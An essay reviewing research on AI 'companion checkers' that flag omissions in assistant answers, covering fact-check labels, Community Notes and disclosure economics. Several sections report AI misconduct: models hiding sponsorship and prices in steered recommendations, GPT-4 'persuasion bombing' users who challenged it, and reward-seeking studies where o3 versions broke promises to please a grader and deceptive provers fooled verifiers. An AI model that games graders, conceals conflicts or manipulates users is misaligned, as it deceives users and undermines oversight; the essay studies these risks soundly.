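A flag that says only "Something may be missing" is close to a general warning that AI makes mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on wrong answers from AI advisers, concludes that such warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment it covers, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail worked better, helping people detect errors in three kinds of task. The case against general warnings isn't settled, though.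 *PaperTrail* (2026), a paper on showing the evidence behind AI answers, cites an experiment in which simple disclaimers that stayed on screen were effective.

The flag should probably include the evidence as well as the missing fact. Participants in *Show me the evidence* opened documents on the same screen far more often than people in earlier experiments clicked links, although the tasks differed. A phone screen may only have room for one quoted sentence and the name of its source. The flag on the ibuprofen answer could quote the leaflet's sentence about blood thinners, and the mortgage flag about set-up costs could quote the lender's list of charges, but a flag about moving house has no document to quote.

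A green "safe" badge would be a verdict on the whole answer with no evidence for the user to inspect, and in a false silence it would be wrong. The DeepMind results count less against bare verdicts than against verdicts with reasons, because a wrong verdict alone did not significantly reduce accuracy, but a wrong verdict with a confidence score did. A badge that said "96% complete" might therefore do more harm than a plain tick, and nobody could work out the percentage for an open question.

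When the checker finds nothing, it could show what it covered. Beside the ibuprofen answer, "Checked the dose. Did not check your other medicines" would show the person with the sore back where the risk remains, unlike "Check finished". But any list of completed checks may reassure people, and a long list of unchecked items would become another disclaimer that people skip. The checker could show only the unchecked item most likely to change the decision. For a question about painkillers, that item is other medicines, so the line would serve almost the same purpose as the conditional flag about blood thinners.

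## What research on fact-checks and warning labels shows

A companion checker's flags would resemble the fact-checks and warning labels on social media posts. Researchers have tested these on tens of thousands of people, far more than have tried any AI warning beside a chatbot. Most of the studies concern false statements rather than omissions, and participants judged posts they had not asked for. These studies are still the best evidence of how much a short notice can change what people believe and how it affects their judgment of items without one.

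### How far corrections and labels change beliefs

In many experiments, people see a correction after they have read a false claim. Martel and Rand, in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, reviewed the smaller literature on labels that appear with the claim, as a companion's flag would. They concluded that such labels reduce both belief and sharing. *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2024) summarises their own 21 experiments, in which 14,133 Americans judged true and false posts. Fact-checkers' warnings reduced belief in the labelled false posts by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.6%. These are relative reductions, so if 40% of people would have believed a post without a label, about 29% would believe it with one.

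Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%, so a checker could have some effect even on users who doubt it. People also don't seem to dismiss a warning because it comes from an AI. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) compared labels from the platform, fact-checkers, other users and AI, and all of them slightly lowered trust in false posts.

Platforms report larger effects. *Fact-checking works* (2024), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, reports that Meta found at least 53% of European users who were about to share a post decided against it after seeing a fact-checker's warning. But that figure has no comparison group, and some people would have changed their minds anyway.

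Estimates for corrections in general vary widely. The 2017 meta-analysis *Debunking* combined results from 6,878 people and found that corrections reduced the influence of misinformation by 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, a very large effect. A later meta-analysis of science misinformation by Chan and Albarracín found an effect of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, the average person who saw a correction would believe the false claim less strongly than about 65% of people who saw no correction.

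The later meta-analysis became known for reporting that attempts to debunk science misinformation were on average unsuccessful, with an effect of 0.11 that could have been due to chance. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this number combined two different measures. One measures how much a correction helped by comparing people who saw a false claim and a correction with people who saw only the claim. The other measures how much false belief remained by comparing the corrected group with people who never saw the claim. Chan and Albarracín had reversed the sign of the second measure and pooled it with the first, so a result of zero meant that corrections removed about as much false belief as they left behind.

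In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2025) defended the pooling but agreed that corrections have an effect. For a companion checker, 0.39 is the more relevant number, because someone who learns about blood thinners doesn't have to unlearn anything in the ibuprofen answer. But it may be too high. Chan and Albarracín note signs that researchers leave studies of ineffective corrections unpublished, and they reproduce a finding from a 2020 meta-analysis by Walter and colleagues that the effects of fact-checks shrink as experiments come closer to real life.

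In two experiments with 6,983 people, *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) found that fact-checks changed beliefs immediately but most of the change disappeared within two weeks. Reminders made the change last longer. The fading hardly matters to someone about to buy a painkiller, but a homeowner may take a month to decide about a mortgage and forget the set-up costs by then. A checker could repeat its flag when the user returns to the subject.

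### When an AI fact-checker is wrong or unsure

The warnings in those experiments were correct, but in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested fact-checks from an AI that was often unsure and sometimes wrong. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw no fact-checks, some always saw ChatGPT's, some could click to see ChatGPT's, and some saw ones written by a person.

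The ChatGPT version dated from early 2023. It was good at recognising false headlines and poor at confirming true ones.

| | Judged true | Unsure | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The researchers measured *discernment*, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. ChatGPT's fact-checks did not improve it. When participants had to see them, discernment fell by 4.5 percentage points, a change that could be due to chance. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines.

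The comparison doesn't show that people prefer human fact-checkers. The human fact-checks gave the right verdict every time and also described the publisher as trustworthy or unreliable, while ChatGPT gave a clear, correct verdict on only 21 of the 40 headlines. Participants who saw the human fact-checks were not told who wrote them and took part about a year after the others.

The harm came from two groups of headlines. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 points. Belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points, and willingness to share them rose by a similar amount. Two headlines are too few to show that uncertainty generally makes people more credulous, but a vague flag such as "This answer may be incomplete, but I'm not sure" could conceivably reassure a user. A conditional flag such as "If you take a blood thinner" is safer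 because the only uncertainty is about the user, who can resolve it immediately.

Participants who could choose opened the fact-check for slightly more than half of the headlines. About half of the participants opened nearly all of the fact-checks, and the rest opened only a few. When ChatGPT had correctly identified a headline as false, people who opened the fact-check were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who left it closed. The fact-check probably didn't cause this, since people may have opened it mainly for headlines they already believed. But many of them evidently read a correct warning and ignored it, which is another problem with showing flags only on request.

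Newer models do better, and better verdicts probably explain much of the difference. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) found in *@Grok Is This True?* that AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. However, Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, the assistant built into X. They didn't when it came from the AI search company Perplexity, so a checker's brand could affect who listens to it.

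### The implied truth effect

Labels can also change how people see the items that have none. When some false headlines carry a warning, readers may assume that someone has checked the rest and found them true. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed that this inference is reasonable. Suppose a reader thinks a headline has a probability *t* of being true, and fact-checkers label a share *c* of false headlines and never label a true one. By Bayes' rule:

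chance that an unlabelled headline is true = *t* / (*t* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*))

If a headline is 50% likely to be true before fact-checking, and fact-checkers catch half of all false headlines, an unlabelled headline is 67% likely to be true. If they catch a tenth, it is 53% likely. Pennycook and colleagues' full model, which allows for fact-checkers' mistakes, also predicts that unlabelled headlines gain credibility.

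Two experiments tested the prediction. In the first, 5,271 people rated 24 headlines, and some participants saw the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half of the false ones. The label made false headlines seem modestly less accurate, but headlines without it seemed more accurate than they did to people who saw no labels. The second experiment asked 1,568 people what they would consider sharing and used a more prominent "FALSE" label. MIT News' *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news* gives the results for false headlines.

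| Labels in use | Would share labelled false headlines | Would share unlabelled false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| None | No labels shown | 29.8% |
| "FALSE" on some false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| The same, plus "TRUE" on some true headlines | 13.7% | 26.9% |

The warnings cut sharing of labelled headlines by 13.7 percentage points but raised sharing of unlabelled ones by 6.4 points. If these effects didn't depend on how many headlines had labels, the warnings would have to cover more than about 32% of false headlines to reduce their total sharing. However, the formula implies that the increase for unlabelled headlines should shrink when people know that labels are rare.

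A companion checker could produce a stronger version of this effect because it checks every answer, whereas a headline without a label may never have been checked. Users can correctly infer that the checker found nothing missing in an unflagged answer, but they may overestimate how many omissions it catches. If 14% of answers were incomplete, as in the European broadcasters' study, about 10% of those that Fox and colleagues' single prompt left unflagged would still lack something important. Someone who assumed that the checker caught 90% of omissions would put the risk below 2%.

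Adding "TRUE" labels removed the effect in the experiment because readers then knew that an unlabelled headline had not been checked. This remedy is less suitable for a companion model because nobody can confirm that an answer to an open question is complete.

Later research suggests that labels can raise or lower belief in claims they don't address. In an experiment described in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), labels on AI-generated images made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with unlabelled, human-made images, which resembles the implied truth effect. The labels also made people more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled images. Other experiments found that fact-checks and media literacy lessons lowered belief in accurate information as well as false information. In an experiment in India, Brazil and the United Kingdom, corrections had no effect on belief in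 uncorrected posts. In Lu, Wang and Yin's film-review experiments, a second opinion that agreed with the AI did not increase reliance on it. The implied truth effect is therefore a risk for designers to test for, and its size in a chat with an assistant is unknown.

### What Community Notes add

Fact-checkers working with Meta have been able to rate a post "missing context", which is the closest social media equivalent to telling users what an AI's answer left out. The large experiments on labels tested warnings about false posts, so their results may not apply to that rating. Community Notes, the X feature that Forethought proposed extending across the web, provides better evidence because a note can supply what a post left out.

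*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on Community Notes. One study found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Another found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the person who wrote the post would delete it. A third found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Miller and colleagues all work on Community Notes, but the studies they cite are by other researchers.

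These results measure how posts spread, not what readers came to believe or do. People also trusted notes written for a particular post more than generic warnings that the post was misleading. This finding is more relevant to a companion's purpose, and it supports naming the missing fact in a flag.

Most posts that people doubt do not get a visible note. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) examined 29,294 posts from January and February 2026 that users had asked Grok to verify. Of these, 15.6% received at least one proposed note and 3.3% had a note on display. Weighting posts by likes raises the share with a displayed note only to 5.3%. The low coverage is partly appropriate, because many of the posts were accurate.

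Notes are also slow compared with a chat, where a companion would have to do the whole job in seconds. A note needs about ten ratings before X will show it. Feeds alert AI note writers to suspect posts, but in June 2026 the median post was already about three hours old when it entered the largest feed and ten hours old when it entered the smallest, which lists the posts that users most want checked.

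### Notes written by AI

X has let outside developers submit AI-written notes since September 2025, but people still decide which ones appear. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. The advantage was smaller among people with stronger political leanings, especially those on the right. It was larger for posts about health and medicine, where good sources exist, and close to zero for posts about AI-generated content.

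Yet only 13% of the AI notes reached the public, compared with 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this to timing, because X made posts available to AI writers only after enough users had reported them, so human notes usually came first and collected more ratings. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. However, raters were judging helpfulness, and a note can seem helpful even if it leaves out something important itself.

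AI writers have since become the main source of notes. In early January 2026, they produced about 18% of the notes that raters found helpful, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. By June, one system, Miller and colleagues' Community Writer, produced 52%. The daily number of helpful notes grew by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. People remain useful for fast-moving or subtle subjects, and for 30% of the posts with a helpful note, no AI had proposed a note.

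The Community Writer's record on its largest feed shows how much filtering lies behind the notes that readers see.

| Stage, June 2026 | Posts remaining |
|---|---|
| Users' behaviour suggested that the post might be misleading | 682,889 |
| A model predicted that a note had a reasonable chance of success | 116,649 |
| The AI drafted a note for a post without one | 76,787 |
| Other models let the note through | 8,981 |
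| Human raters found the note helpful | 946 |

About one in 80 posts with a drafted note ended up with a helpful one. Many of the others failed for lack of ratings rather than quality, since more than half of all undecided notes had fewer than ten. Still, the 97% accuracy figure describes notes that people wrote and rated in public, whereas only the companion's own filters would check a flag on a private answer before the reader saw it. The Community Writer compares each draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. This may be the most transferable part of the design, because a companion could keep a similar record of the flags that users found useful.

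X has also tried combining AI and human writers. In Collaborative Notes, which it introduced in February 2026, Grok drafts a note and contributors improve it through ratings and suggestions (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026).

### People who ask an AI to check a post

People who reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" want a second opinion on a text while they are reading it, much like users of a companion checker. Renault and colleagues counted about 1.67 million English-language requests of this kind to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, though they lowered the count to about 1.56 million in a later version of their paper. People clearly want quick checks, at least when they can ask for one in a few words.

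On 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Breaking news is harder to check, and DeVerna and colleagues had warned that AI fact-checkers would have trouble with events too recent for their training data. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) covers a period when fake AI footage and recycled war videos spread widely on X and users turned to Grok to check them. A companion that checked answers about the news would need current sources, and on some questions it would have to show users that it had found none.

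Wack and Warren found that 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred only to unnamed reports or searches. Most answers therefore gave users little help in judging the evidence for themselves, which some of the displays discussed earlier would let them do.

Around half of the posts that people doubted in Wack and Warren's study were accurate, judging by Grok's verdicts. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4% true. Grok makes mistakes, but Perplexity agreed with about four in five of its verdicts in a sample. Community Notes can't help with the accurate posts, because X doesn't display notes that confirm a post. Contributors had written 2,981 such notes for posts in the collection.

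A companion that showed only flags would have the same weakness. Suppose the person with the sore back wrongly suspects that the ibuprofen dose is too high and decides to take half. The dose is correct, so the companion flags nothing and the mistake goes uncorrected. The companion could help by also answering questions about particular points, with replies such as "The leaflet gives the same dose." That reply would confirm the dose without vouching for the whole answer.

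People who ask Grok already have a doubt, however, and the user of an incomplete answer usually has none.

### From scrolling past a post to asking a question

Some differences favour the companion. A person who has asked about painkillers wants the information and is about to use it, whereas someone scrolling through social media may barely notice a label. The flag also arrives before the user has grown attached to the answer. In the 2017 meta-analysis, corrections worked less well when people had come up with their own reasons to believe the misinformation. Few people also have political views that would make them resist a correction about ibuprofen.

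Other differences make the companion's job harder. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of how people judge headlines, found that people were more sceptical of headlines laid out as social media posts than of headlines in plain text. Users probably trust an assistant's answer more than a social media post, especially as they chose to ask for it. The experiments by DeVerna and Pennycook also showed participants equal numbers of true and false headlines. Serious omissions in assistants' answers may be much rarer, in which case a larger share of a companion's flags would be wrong.

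Omission flags also need a different measure of success. A label on a false post works if people disbelieve the post and don't share it, whereas a flag about an omission should leave the user's trust in the rest of the answer intact. Experiments that measure whether people believe a headline can't show whether this happens. Researchers testing omission flags would need to ask participants about the missing fact separately from the facts the answer got right.

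## How the assistant being checked may adapt

A developer can change an assistant in response to the checker's flags, whereas a social media post stays the same after a fact-checker labels it. Changing the assistant may give users fuller answers, or only answers that the checker doesn't flag. Which is more likely depends partly on why the assistant leaves things out.

### Why an assistant leaves things out

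The assistant may have left a warning about blood thinners out of its ibuprofen answer because it keeps its answers short, which is how the Swedish broadcaster SVT explained Copilot's high rate of missing context. It may also have left the warning out because the person with the sore back never mentioned warfarin.

Training an assistant to please users can also cause omissions, since raters may not notice what is missing. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Scaled Cognition, points out that developers optimise for things like speed, user satisfaction and helpfulness, none of which is the same as truth. Poonsiriwong and colleagues mention an extreme case in which OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because the assistant excessively validated users' harmful or delusional statements. A milder form of this tendency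 could lead an assistant to leave out the fact that spoils a homeowner's plan to switch mortgages.

Finally, the provider may earn money from what the user buys. A provider that profits from an omission has a reason to keep leaving the information out after someone points it out, while one whose assistant is too brief or poorly informed would probably welcome the correction.

### Sponsored recommendations

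*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes seven conflicts between a chatbot's user and the company that runs it. In two of them, the company benefits when the chatbot leaves out that a recommendation is sponsored or that a sponsored product has a flaw.

In one experiment, 23 models acted as flight-booking agents. Their instructions encouraged them to favour certain airlines but did not require it. Eighteen recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poorer.

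Some models also withheld facts that might have put the user off. Qwen 3 Next concealed prices in roughly a quarter of unfavourable comparisons. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight less often than most models did, but in a test of disclosure it failed to mention sponsorship 98% of the time. A checker could easily notice a missing price, since any comparison of flights needs one, but it would struggle to notice undisclosed sponsorship because the user's side of the conversation doesn't show the company's instructions.

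*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people notice such steering. In the experiment, 2,012 regular readers of e-books chose an e-book from a catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The software marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book and how well they identified the promoted ones afterwards. People who reported no bias scored zero for identification.

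| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

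Only 22.3% of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce its influence. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw which books were sponsored but did not take this into account when judging the chatbot's advice.

The chatbot persuaded people largely by underselling the other books. It described those books briefly and flatly or added caveats, and wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book. These two tactics were the strongest predictors of people choosing a sponsored book. Because the models chose their own tactics, though, the study can't show that these two caused the choices. The chatbot rarely invented claims, so a checker for false statements would have found little to flag. A companion checker might have pointed out that the answer barely described the alternatives.

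The experiment provides less evidence about harm. Sponsored books were picked at random, so they were not necessarily worse choices, and people kept their chosen book instead of taking a dollar at about the same rate in every group. A real sponsor may pay to promote a product that users would reject if they knew more about it.

### Advertising in assistants today

Advertising has since become a large business for at least one assistant. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) showed that a model could include advertisements in its answers while losing only about 2% of its performance on certain benchmarks. That same year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). In January 2026, OpenAI announced its first tests of advertisements.

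By the end of August, ChatGPT's advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published in October, reports a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. ChatGPT shows ads on the Free and Go plans and selects them based on the topic of the current conversation (Pogorelec (2026), *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*). In August, Southern's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed its advertising rules four times since March.

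OpenAI says that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers, and it labels advertisements and keeps them separate from the answers (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026)). The system that selects the advertisements runs separately from the one that writes replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). In the experiments, however, the model that wrote the answer had instructions to promote the sponsor. The experiments therefore show what a chatbot can do when instructed to promote a sponsor, but they are not evidence that ChatGPT's answers favour advertisers. They apply more directly to a travel company or shop that runs its own assistant and writes its instructions.

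### What silence tells a buyer

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a buyer can lead a seller to reveal unfavourable facts voluntarily just by assuming the worst about anything the seller doesn't disclose.

Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth £0, £50 or £100. The seller knows its value and can prove it or say nothing, but cannot lie. The buyer pays whatever the product is worth on average, given what they know. If every seller stays silent, the buyer pays £50. A seller whose product is worth £100 will then prove it and get the full price. Silence now means the product is worth £0 or £50, so the buyer pays £25 when the seller is silent, and a seller whose product is worth £50 does better by proving its value. Only worthless products remain undisclosed, and the buyer pays nothing for them.

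Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this process can stop early if the buyer thinks the seller may not have the information. Suppose half of all sellers don't know what their product is worth. They stay silent, and their products are worth £50 on average. Sellers who know their product is worthless, a sixth of all sellers, stay silent too. The average value of the silent sellers' products is (½ × £50 + ⅙ × £0) / (½ + ⅙), or £37.50, so a seller who knows the product is worthless can stay silent and still be paid £37.50.

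The process never starts if the buyer doesn't know that there is anything to disclose.

| What the buyer believes | Price of a product when the seller is silent | What the seller of a worthless product gains by silence |
|---|---|---|
| The seller knows the value | £0 | Nothing |
| Half of sellers don't know the value | £37.50 | £37.50 |
| There is no missing fact to ask about | £50 | £50 |

The person with the sore back is in the bottom row because they don't know that blood thinners matter. A companion checker supplies that kind of knowledge. For the homeowner, it could show the flag "The answer doesn't say what it costs to leave this mortgage early."

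An assistant often leaves something out because it doesn't know it, so the flag moves the user to the middle row at best. A direct question narrows the possibilities, because an assistant that has the information must then give it, refuse or make a false statement. The theory rules out lying, but chatbots can give false answers. A checker would still catch a false answer more easily than an omission.

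The theory also assumes that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. Salvi and colleagues' labels told people that the chatbot had a motive to mislead them, and most still chose a sponsored book. But the labels did not identify what the chatbot had played down, so the result does not show whether a more specific flag would have worked.

### When hiding a fact stops paying

A checker can discourage deliberate omissions if being caught is expensive enough. Suppose a provider gains *G* when its assistant hides a fact and nobody notices, and loses *L* when a checker exposes the omission. With a detection rate of *d*, the provider's average gain from hiding the fact is:

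(1 − *d*)*G* − *dL*

This falls below zero when *G* is less than *d*(*G* + *L*). Hiding therefore pays unless:

*d* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

At the 36.9% detection rate of Fox and colleagues' single prompt, *L* must be more than about 1.7 times *G* (0.631/0.369). If hiding a fee earns the provider a £20 commission, exposure must cost it more than about £34.

False alarms weaken the deterrent because they also penalize a provider that hides nothing. If each false flag also leads to a loss of *L*, an honest provider loses *fL* on average, where *f* is the false-alarm rate. Honesty is then the better choice only if *L* exceeds (1 − *d*)*G* / (*d* − *f*). With the same prompt's false-alarm rate of 6.2%, the minimum loss rises from 1.7 to about 2.1 times the gain.

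The share of users who have a checker matters much more. If the provider can't tell who has one, the detection rate across all its users is *d* multiplied by that share. The table leaves out false alarms.

| Share of users with a checker | Detection rate across all users | Loss needed to deter hiding |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.9% | 1.7 × *G* |
| 10% | 3.7% | 26 × *G* |
| 1% | 0.37% | 270 × *G* |

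A checker with few users could still deter omissions if those users compared their flags. Suppose an assistant hides the same fee from 1,000 people, ten of whom have a checker. About four of the ten would see a flag, compared with fewer than one on average if the answer were complete. That pattern could attract a journalist or regulator, and the provider could then lose far more than one commission. Wu and colleagues note that failing to disclose sponsorship could breach American rules on deceptive practices. But the loss would deter the provider only if it outweighed the gains from all 1,000 conversations.

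It is also unclear how much a provider loses when a user sees a flag. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who recognised that an assistant was steering them still often picked the promoted option. If users buy the product anyway, the provider loses little by being exposed. The threat of exposure can also deter only deliberate omissions, because an assistant can't mention a fact it has missed.

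### Training against a checker

A developer could train an assistant to pass a checker without intending to hide anything. The obvious way to use the checker's flags is to treat each one as a mistake and reward the assistant during training for answers that get none. This would produce complete answers if the checker were perfect, but with an imperfect checker it may also reward answers that the checker doesn't flag but that leave the user no better informed.

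Long lists of caveats are the most likely example. Suppose a flag subtracts *P* points from the assistant's reward, an extra caveat has probability *q* of preventing that flag, and the added length subtracts *c* points. Adding the caveat raises the average reward whenever *qP* is greater than *c*. If a flag subtracts 10 points and length isn't penalised, every caveat with any chance of preventing a flag is worth adding. If each caveat's length subtracts half a point, only those with more than a 5% chance are. A developer who penalised flags but not length could end up with an assistant that answers the question about a sore back by repeating most of the package leaflet. The answer would include the warning about blood thinners, but the user might not read far enough to see it.

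Earlier work on "prover-verifier" training suggests that how a model adapts to a checker depends heavily on the reward. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained one model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems and a smaller one, the verifier, to judge them. They rewarded a helpful prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and a deceptive prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. As training went on, people working under time pressure became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions and worse at checking the deceptive prover's. The researchers could reward correctness separately because the problems had known answers. Open questions have no such answers, so a developer who rewards an assistant for drawing no flags on them cannot reward correctness in the same way.

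Newer evidence suggests that models can learn to pursue a grader's approval in general. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents, which taught one copy that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and taught the other the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to choose between finishing the work and keeping an explicit promise.

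| Version of the model | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a model in everyday use as a kind of grader, so a companion checker could count as one too. An assistant with this tendency might give fuller answers when it expected a checker to read them. The study did not test this, and its models were research versions doing mostly coding tasks, so it can't show how common the behaviour would be in a released assistant.

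Developers can reduce the risk by measuring what people learn from an answer. For example, they could ask test readers whether someone on a blood thinner should take ibuprofen, and reward the assistant when the readers get it right. They could also use one checker for training and keep another for testing. If flags from the training checker fell while flags from the other stayed the same, the assistant would probably have learned only how to avoid the training checker's flags.

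### When a user challenges the answer

A flag often leads to a follow-up question, so the assistant's reply to that question matters too. Researchers at MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick recorded how GPT-4 responded when management consultants questioned its work. According to Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used the model to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

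GPT-4 generally kept its recommendation and defended it more forcefully as the consultants pushed back. It first added supporting statistics and other information. If the challenge continued, it apologised, flattered the consultant and promised more transparency without changing its position. It then used a wider range of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its rapport with the consultant. The researchers called this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model produced large amounts of unrequested data and analysis, which could overwhelm users. A user who asked about a missing fact might likewise receive so much extra material that the fact was hard to find.

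The study recommends checking answers outside the chat and having separate "judge agents" criticise them. These agents are similar to a companion checker, but the study did not test whether they would help.

The finding may not fully apply today. The education writer Stephen Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the business case may not have had a correct answer, in which case the model was not clearly wrong to defend its recommendation. Accounts of the study also differ on its size. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244 consultants, but only 72 of them tried to validate the model's answers, which may explain the difference.

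An assistant may also push back less when it is asked about an omission. The consultants were disputing a recommendation, whereas a homeowner who asks about set-up costs lets the assistant add information without withdrawing anything it has said. But an assistant may also agree too readily. Axios describes how chatbots tell users they are exactly right and then often make another error. If a checker raises a false alarm about ibuprofen, such an assistant could confirm a danger that doesn't exist.

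### How visible checks could help

Some of the same evidence is more hopeful. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, the later model broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed its grader rewarded honesty. A model that does what its grader rewards could therefore disclose more useful information if its grader rewarded that, at least while it expected someone to check.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight experiment with ten open models and two from OpenAI, and tested ways for users to protect themselves. Asking for a table worked best, cutting the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in the open models and to zero in OpenAI's. A table may help because it puts the prices side by side and leaves a visible gap when one is missing. The result comes from repeated runs of models rather than from people making purchases, and users would have to know to ask.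 A companion could suggest the request. The assistant could also offer a comparison without being asked if its developer knew that checkers would flag a one-sided answer.

Competition could add to the pressure. If one assistant always states the fee for leaving a mortgage early, users may wonder why another never mentions it. Developers could also use flags to find ordinary gaps in an assistant's answers. If many people who ask about painkillers see the same warning about blood thinners, adding one sentence to the answer would also help people without a checker.

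No published user trial appears to have tested an assistant that had been told it was being checked. The AI Watchdog chatbot followed a script, and the warden sent its advice only to the user. A suitable trial would tell the assistant about the checker in a random half of conversations, then compare how many important facts it left out, how long its answers were and what users understood. The trial would also need to continue after developers had trained the assistant on the checker's flags, to measure the effect of that training.

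## Running a checker: cost, privacy, independence and current products

The assistant's provider could build a checker into its product, an outside developer could sell one as a browser extension or app, or users could run one on their own devices. The table compares the three arrangements.

| | Built in by the provider | Third-party extension or app | Model on the user's device |
|---|---|---|---|
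| What it can see | The whole conversation, hidden instructions and retrieved sources | Text on the page, or only what the user selects | Text on the page, plus private files the user would not upload |
| Who pays | The provider, through subscriptions or advertising | The user, or whoever buys the user's data | The user, in hardware and electricity |
| Whose interests it serves | Mainly the provider's | The developer's, which may match the user's | Mostly the user's, though another company trained the model |
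| Who can switch it off | The provider, or an employer's administrator | The user, the developer or the browser's store | The user, or the browser company if it supplies the model |

A built-in checker has access to the most information, but its provider may profit from an omission. An outside checker avoids that conflict but depends on an extension store, and Google runs both the largest store and an assistant whose omissions such checkers would report.

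### Microsoft's Critique

Critique, a feature of the Researcher agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the best-known product in which one company's model reviews another's answer. According to Microsoft's support page, OpenAI's GPT writes a research report, and Anthropic's Claude then reviews the draft to improve its structure and completeness. Claude also favours reputable sources and makes sure that citations support the main statements.

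Critique improves the report before delivery instead of advising the reader, so it is not a companion checker. The user has no flag to misread or ignore, which avoids most of the problems with trust. But the user also doesn't learn what the first draft left out, and can't tell if the second model made the report worse.

A related feature, Council, comes closer to reporting omissions. GPT and Claude each write a full report on the same question, and a cover letter describes where they agree, where they differ and what each one adds (Microsoft's *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* (2026)). A fact that appears in only one report may be an omission from the other, but comparing the reports can't reveal a fact that both omit.

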